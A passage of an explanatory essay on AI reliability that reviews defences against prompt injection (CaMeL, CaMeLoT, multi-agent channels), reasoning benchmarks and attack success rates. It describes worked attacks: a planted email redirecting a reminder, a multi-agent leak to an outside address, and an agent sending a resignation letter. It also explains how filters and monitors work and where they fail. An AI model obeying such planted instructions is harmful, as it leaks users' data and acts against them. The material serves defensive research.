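1. The privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
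2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, including the attacker's instruction. It has no tool for forwarding messages, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. The worst it can do is return the attacker's address in place of Bob's.
4. The interpreter stores the address. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it gets the same tag.
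5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it applies a policy that the user or developer has set. If the recipient is a known contact, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

The first three steps protect the control flow (which tools the system uses and in what order). The program is complete before the system reads any untrusted text, much as a parameterised query fixes a command's structure before the visitor's text arrives. The last two steps protect the data flow (the values that pass between tools). Willison's original design lacked these two steps and would have sent the reminder in this example to the attacker.

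The tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy can therefore also stop the assistant from sending a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to read it, even if that person is in the user's address book.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such agents mathematically and states that changing data labelled untrusted should never change a value the system treats as trusted. This property covers every possible text, including attacks nobody has seen before. CaMeL also avoids the main problem with Zhang and colleagues' modified model, which suppresses untrusted text and so could hardly summarise a web page. CaMeL's quarantined model can read the page normally because its output cannot change the plan.

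The guarantee covers less than a user might expect. A web page can still fool the quarantined model into producing a false summary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a summary could repeat a planted instruction, which the person reading it might follow. A plan can also contain a choice, such as paying a refund if the email shows that the head of department has approved it. An attacker cannot add a step to that plan, but a false claim of approval may be enough to trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It is the same problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised, and separating data from instructions does not solve it.

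### What the protection costs

Some ordinary requests do not fit the design. If a user asks the assistant to follow the steps in a manual, the privileged model cannot plan those steps because it is not allowed to read the manual. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes this as a fundamental limitation of systems that separate planning from reading. Policies are also harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. "Send email" has a clear meaning, but a mouse click could do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer.

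Researchers have measured how many tasks CaMeL completes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a lower rate for a version of CaMeL that its developers adapted to their own set-up. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the rival completed 59. The adaptation and the choice of model may account for much of the gap between the two rates, so neither is a fixed property of CaMeL's design.

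The main reason to trust CaMeL is the argument that no text can add a step to its plan, which applies even to attacks that nobody has tried. The 629 failed attacks are weaker evidence, since a filter could have the same record and still fail on the next attack.

CaMeL also needs people to write its policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system asks the user, and users who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues say plainly that prompt injection is not yet solved, and they list these burdens among their reasons.

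### Secure parts in an insecure system

A guarantee for one agent may fail when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

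The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as user instructions and so trusted the whole text. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also to an outside address named in the planted instruction. Each agent had kept to a plan based on its own user's request, but the attack worked because the planted text was no longer treated as untrusted once the coordinator passed it on.

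Peters-Gill and colleagues generalize this result. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks the guarantee as a whole if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They propose passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels to preserve the tags.

On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. An attacker could deliberately target the remaining gap in the 0.2% case, which a developer who looked only at the benchmark might have accepted. The researchers found the gap by examining what the guarantee assumed. The new protocol completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

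### Does reliable reasoning need symbols?

Lean and CaMeL's interpreter are both symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Given "every A is a B" and "x is an A", such a program derives "x is a B" whether A stands for "cat" or a newly invented word. A neural network learns from examples, and nothing in its design ensures that it will treat the new word the same way. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that reliable reasoning needs symbolic machinery. This position is called neurosymbolic because it would combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

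Many language models already use calculators, run code and submit proofs to Lean, but tool use satisfies the position only if the model cannot bypass the tool. An assistant with a calculator can decide not to use it, enter the wrong sum, or copy the answer incorrectly. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's ability to call an outside service does not guarantee that the resulting actions will achieve the goal. In LLM-Modulo, by contrast, the model cannot release a plan that VAL has rejected.

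CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues call neurosymbolic, meets this stricter standard. It adds a step to CaMeL between writing the plan and running it. One program converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, and a second checks every path against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident team". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the language model revises the plan. This is the loop from LLM-Modulo, applied to security. The check is deliberately conservative for plans with repeated steps, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

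The neurosymbolic position is convincing as a claim about guarantees, because nobody has a method for certifying an argument written in ordinary English and every strong guarantee described here comes from a symbolic component. It is less convincing as a claim about what neural networks can do. Claude had to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Lean could check it. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's 722 papers came without any Lean code, and by mid-November a sign error had led to the retraction of three of them. More errors may come to light, but three in 400 would be a low error rate for research mathematics without a symbolic check. A low error rate is still not a guarantee, and nobody could have told in advance which three papers would be wrong.

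### Guaranteed safe AI and the specification problem

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach from proofs and emails to AI systems that act in the physical world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The proof may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of a specified harm is below one in a million.

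The earlier examples are simple cases of this scheme. A theorem in Lean is a specification that needs no world model, because mathematics does not depend on events. VAL needs a small one, which describes what happens when a robot moves a block. CaMeL needs a description of what each tool does. A system that sets insulin doses would need a far more complex model, which would have to predict how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and illness. If those predictions were poor, the system could harm the patient even though the proof was valid. Researchers can only check such a model by comparing it with the world, so part of the assurance would again be empirical.

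Many critics think that the specification is the harder part, since most of what people ask of language models, such as a good essay or a tactful condolence letter, has no exact definition of success. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a verifier for essay writing is unlikely to be possible. Rando and colleagues made the same objection about harm, which a safety specification would need to define.

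Supporters can reply that a specification does not have to be complete to be useful. A recruiter cannot define the best candidate, but can require that the system never reveals an applicant's salary and never emails anyone outside the company. In NASA's mission planning, as Kambhampati and colleagues describe it, each critic can at best certify that it has no objection to a plan. A plan that passes every critic may still be bad, but it won't have the faults the critics test for. This reply is good when people can list the faults they fear most, but weak when the main danger is something they haven't thought of.

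AI systems could help write specifications, and CaMeLoT already uses a language model to turn users' requests into formal rules. People would then have to check that the rules mean what the users intended, which is difficult even in mathematics. The Xena post describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs ever. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. By far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

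That kind of evidence is much weaker for safety. A mathematician who accidentally makes a theorem too strong, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, will find that they cannot prove it. A safety specification is more likely to be too weak, which makes it easier to satisfy. If a policy forbids sending confidential files to unknown addresses but does not mention shared calendars, a verifier will approve an assistant that pastes the files' contents into a public calendar entry.

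## How far training has repaired reasoning failures

Proof checkers can't check the answers to most questions people ask a language model, because nobody has specified exactly what counts as a correct answer. For those questions, people have to rely on the model's training. Training has made many of the reasoning errors of 2023 and 2024 rare. It may have removed their causes, or only raised the difficulty at which they appear.

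### School problems with new names and numbers

By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021, but the problems were on the internet, so models could have seen them during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates, varying the names and numbers but keeping the solution steps the same. They tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

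In one math problem with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
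|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Gary Marcus, in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, concluded that nobody could build reliable agents from models that work this way.

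The drop in accuracy on problems with new names and numbers is weaker evidence than it first seemed. o1-preview's fall from 96.0% to 92.7% amounts to about three of the 100 original problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which could account for the drop in four of the eight. The effect of larger numbers was no longer significant when the models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer.

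This criticism doesn't apply to the irrelevant remarks, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points with these remarks included, and neither chance nor larger numbers could plausibly explain a drop of that size.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness by fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on such problems but got worse on problems with two. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. But their own table includes a counterexample, o1-preview, which did as well with two extra conditions as with none. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, a very different method from fine-tuning on more examples. Irrelevant remarks still misled it, though less often than GPT-4o.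 In one problem, it reduced today's prices by 10% because of a remark that prices had been 10% lower the year before.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the same researchers, asked how far the new training had helped. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles to study reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

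- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single line of squares have to change places by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
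- In Blocks World, which Kambhampati and colleagues also used, the player restacks blocks.

The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n − 1 of them out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. A program checked every move, so illegal moves were caught however persuasive the explanation was.

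Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between puzzles and models, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy.

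Two findings suggest that the length of the answers alone did not cause the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote shorter chains of thought, although it was well below its output limit. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same size.

### What the collapse measured

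The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was mostly written by Claude. According to a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen meant it as satire and was dismayed when people took it for serious research. But it raised one objection that nobody has answered. Shojaee and colleagues tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that has no solution, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

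Those impossible cases cannot explain the whole result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of output tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a complete list of moves for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not for 13 disks. However, most models failed before nine disks, and Lawsen accepted that they had stopped or gone wrong well before reaching the limit. Marcus also pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that eight disks take only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit.

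Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections, about answer length and unsolvable puzzles, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to remove length as an obstacle, but the model still struggled starting at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble starting at four disks and often moved the same pieces back and forth endlessly. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

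Gemini's success on the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs is weaker evidence of long reasoning than the number of moves suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this 98 times before a final crossing gets everyone over without separating a pair. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple routine works, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

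The sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi may also have a simpler explanation than a breakdown of reasoning, since even a small error rate per move compounds as solutions get longer. By LeCun's formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move has a 73% chance of solving five disks without a mistake, 28% for seven and less than 1% for nine, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Shojaee and colleagues point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

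In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, a retest with newer models, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, to six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Those two remained stable on River Crossing, but in general accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell abruptly past a size that depended on the task. Improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. The arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts Utsho and colleagues' assumption that a model really following a method would get worse gradually, since a model that follows the right method with a small error rate would also seem to collapse.

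### Should the model have had a computer?

Another group of critics objected that the experiment took away the tools a model would normally use. According to *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025), Khan and colleagues (2025) argued that the failures came from execution in a restrictive test, not from an inability to reason. In an experiment that supports this, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

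Marcus replied that this supported his own position, because a program is symbolic. He compared the experiment to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand so that the examiner can find out whether they understand the method. He added that a model may have memorised a program for a famous puzzle, which would help little with a new one.

Both sides are right about different questions. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi in place of a neural network is no evidence that the network can carry out a long procedure without error. But someone who only needs the puzzle solved does not care which part of the system solves it. Willison (2025) took this second view in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saying that the models were useful to him whether or not they could solve the puzzle.

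Marcus also argued that developers who see a model succeed on tasks of one size learn little about how it will do on the next size up. Some large models could solve the puzzle with six disks but not with eight, and nobody could have predicted the limit. Larger models have different limits, but developers still have to find them by trial. This argument doesn't depend on puzzles or on what counts as understanding.

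In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) propose defining reasoning ability as the ability to stay accurate on problems whose shortest solutions are more complex than any in the model's training. For example, a model that has learned to read the Roman numerals XIV and XX should also be able to read LXXXIX. They argue that more data alone can never secure this ability, because there will always be a problem more complex than the most complex training example. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a trained model will fail on the more complex problem, and a user may never need problems beyond some finite size.

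### Rewarding correct answers

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the emergence of these models to reinforcement learning. A common version of this training has four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer the developer knows.
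2. A program checks the final answers. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code.
3. Each solution gets a score relative to the average for that problem. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so a right one scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring solutions more likely and those in low-scoring solutions less likely. The process then repeats with other problems.

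When training rewards correct answers, a model can learn to check its work, abandon an approach that isn't working, or split a problem into cases without developers having to demonstrate these habits. If solutions that use one of them are right more often, that habit becomes more common.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks addresses one known cause of error. Pre-training rewards a model for likely text, and a common mistake can be more likely than the truth, whereas this training rewards only answers that the check finds correct. It is still an empirical mitigation, because it works directly only on problems that can be checked automatically, and even there it makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. The check usually covers only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward.

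*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested how much a chain of thought helps models trained this way. It compared their answers with reasoning switched on and off on 1,037 past questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with reasoning and 95.5% without it, so reasoning removed almost three quarters of the errors. It corrected 38 wrong answers and introduced three new errors. For Claude Opus 4, nearly all the benefit was in logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension.

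### New ability or better use of old ability

When all eight solutions in the procedure above are wrong, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem. It can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. This led some researchers to suspect that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities and only makes the model use its existing ones more consistently.

Researchers compare reasoning and non-reasoning models by giving them many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. With one attempt, a trained model with an 80% chance per attempt is far better than the first model, but with 100 attempts it is hardly better. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Shojaee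 and colleagues discuss, reported that reasoning and non-reasoning models converge when given enough attempts.

Shojaee and colleagues found that other models did about as well as reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when both kinds had the same amount of computing for repeated attempts. But the reasoning models led on newer problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and by more in 2025. The newer problems may have needed abilities that the other models lacked, or the other models may have seen more of the older problems in training. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which counts against the idea that the 2025 problems were harder. The researchers also tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control, and the reasoning models led at medium difficulty with equal computing.

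For long tasks, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and it has only a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 60% of the time. Training makes the whole problem solvable in practice, even though the base model could already do each step.

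The dispute also matters less to users than to theorists. Someone who asks a model about a contract gets one answer and has no program that could pick the correct one out of a hundred. For that person, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 80% is a large improvement, though not a guarantee, even if training added no ability in the disputed sense.

### The position in late 2026

By 2026 the examples that started this debate looked very easy. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus had called language models great on familiar problems and suspect on anything else. That view is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann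 hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026.

Progress on less famous problems has also been fast. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) set 100 mathematics questions, 41 of which no model solved in the first round of testing. When the researchers repeated the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.

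METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this at about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

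Results from everyday work are less even. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

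Agents fail at more than half of tasks lasting a few hours, whereas models manage half of METR's tasks at 27 hours. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two organisations tested different systems on different work. Part of the reason for the gap is probably that METR's tasks have a clear test of success, which reinforcement learning also needs. A research task at a company often starts from a vague request, and doing it well can depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. If this is right, training has moved the failures towards problems whose answers are hard to check, as well as towards harder problems.

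Critics sometimes underrate the progress by relying on old examples. Marcus's *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* cites the survey by Song and colleagues as evidence that even the newest models have trouble everywhere. But several of the failures in the survey come from systems that were already old, so they don't show how often current models fail. GPT-4 Turbo read a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1% on a card-matching game after the rule changed without warning, which Song and colleagues took as a lack of flexibility.

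### Errors that remain

Newer studies are better evidence of what training has not repaired. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 100 randomly chosen problems reported in real software projects. An experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than an hour for 91 of them. Each model tried each problem three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed.

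The researchers reviewed every failure by hand. The models were good at finding the faulty part of the program, which people often find hard. They more often went wrong in deciding how to fix it, for example by repairing only part of the problem or needlessly rewriting a large section. When the person reporting a problem had guessed at its cause, all three models tended to build their solution around the guess, even if it was wrong. This resembles the irrelevant remark about the kiwis, except that a user's guess often is relevant, and a good engineer would consider it and then check it.

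The failure count overstates how often language models fail as of late 2026. The automatic tests rejected some correct repairs, Jiang and colleagues deliberately used a very simple set-up without separate planning, and none of the three models is its developer's latest.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the model that it could leave the code unchanged helped more. The researchers suggest that it had not learned to recognise a mistaken instruction. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model trained only on real bugs is never rewarded for declining to fix one.

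Longer reasoning also did not help with a weakness in how models judge sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models trusted a claim more if its source described a method, whether or not the numbers in the description made sense. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B behaved this way both with and without reasoning enabled.

Reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. *BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense with questions that invite a wrong assumption. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Claude's small overall gain hides larger changes in both directions, since its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions about what a speaker really wants but fell by 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

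### Average accuracy and reliability

A model's average accuracy is the share of questions in a collection that it answers correctly. Its reliability on a particular question is the chance that it answers that question correctly whenever asked. Training can raise average accuracy considerably while leaving reliability low on many questions.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* asked each question 20 times, which makes it possible to see both. The third column is calculated from the other two.

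| Model | Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Share of all runs correct | Share of runs correct on the questions it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 52% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 15% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 20% | 51% |

Claude Opus 4.7 could solve more of the questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it answered those questions correctly only about a third of the time. The better choice depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can ask 20 times and keep the answer that passes. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer would do better with Gemini.

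BrainBench found a similar difference between models' accuracy and their consistency on repeated questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 74.3% of the time but consistent on only 58.0% of the questions. GPT-5.4 was less accurate, at 70.7%, but more consistent, at 63.0%.

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, one with a 10% chance of error on every question and the other always failing on the same tenth of the questions. If the developer takes the most common of five independent answers, and the result counts as wrong whenever at least three are wrong, the first model's error rate falls from 10% to about 0.9%. The second model's stays at 10% because it repeats its mistakes. Asking a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes, and all three models in the study by Jiang and colleagues tended to follow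 a user's wrong guess.

Long tasks require more reliability than a 50% success rate. If failures on METR's tasks occurred at a constant rate, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete four-hour tasks about 90% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The real figures will differ because failures don't occur that evenly, but a person who cannot check the work should expect the safe task length to be far below 27 hours.

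An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. With OpenAI's success rates, an agent whose tasks were 90% monitoring training runs and 10% writing serving code would succeed 74% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the same agent would succeed 30% of the time. For ordinary users the mix changes slowly, and a developer can measure it and direct training at the weak spots, but someone who wants the model to fail can choose only questions that it gets wrong.

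## How far training and filters have reduced prompt attacks

Developers also defend models against people who choose inputs to make them fail. They find attacks that work, train the model to resist them, and add filters to catch some of the rest. This has made known prompt injections much less likely to succeed, and on some tests the best-protected systems stop all of them. But the success rate depends heavily on the attacker. In one test from September 2026, planted instructions worked against Claude Opus 5 in 3% of attempts, but an improved attacker raised this to 91%.

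### The attack-and-repair loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company defends Atlas, a web browser whose built-in agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent.

1. The attacker writes a possible injection, such as the text of an email, and sends it to a simulator.
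2. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection, and may go back to the simulator several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist. The agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task.
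5. Engineers use the same attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

In one attack found this way, the attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, and can use far more computing power than most criminals could afford. It found kinds of attack that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. However, a real attacker needs only one attack that OpenAI has missed. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, and it advises users to keep the agent logged out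 of accounts the agent doesn't need.

Filters catch some of the attacks that training misses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model in July, describes two kinds. Probes check whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier then checks the model's next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A setting called auto mode combines the two.

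Meta offers a similar pair of filters for its open models. According to VentureBeat, the filters cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

### One attempt and many

In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 was still more robust than competing models from Google and OpenAI, where attack success rates reached 92%.

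If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Both predictions are too high, especially the second.

The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 37% of targets resist every attack, and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. One attempt on a random target then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts on the same target succeed 34% of the time, and a hundred succeed 63% of the time. These rates almost exactly match the measured ones. Other mixtures of targets would fit too, so the measurements don't show that any target is unbreakable. Attempts may also resemble one another, in which case a model that resists the first will probably resist the next.

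In Anthropic's July test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. An attacker who discovers which tasks are vulnerable can concentrate on them, so the average understates the risk to people who use the agent for those tasks.

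Attackers can also make many attempts at once by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance, about one would succeed. But agents built on the same model tend to respond to the same email in the same way, so the attacker is more likely to hijack either almost none of them or many.

### Rates on a shared benchmark

Anthropic's newer figures come from a different benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. By September, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below shows the formula's results for the one-attempt rates, which Anthropic rounds to a tenth of a percentage point.

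| Model | Version | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Formula's prediction for fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

In the July version, the attack success rate at fifteen attempts fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5's higher rate in September doesn't mean the model got worse, because the September version contained new attacks and Gray Swan ran it with some of Anthropic's misuse filters switched on. For the same reason, comparing Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts with Opus 5's 2.0% at fifteen doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved.

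Other developers' models were less robust. GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and the two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than both. In September the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. Anthropic published these comparisons, but Gray Swan wrote the benchmark and ran the September tests. The September results exclude models targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attacks written for one model tend to work best on that model.

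Newer models are not always more robust. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests. It also reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to other services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Opus 5's rate in the computer-use test without a chain of thought rose from the 0.39% that Anthropic reported in July to 3.57% after a mistake was corrected. Gray Swan had discovered that some runs labelled as having no chain of thought had used one.

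Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November, and OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6. Given the earlier reversals, these models may be less robust than the ones in the table.

### No successes in the browser

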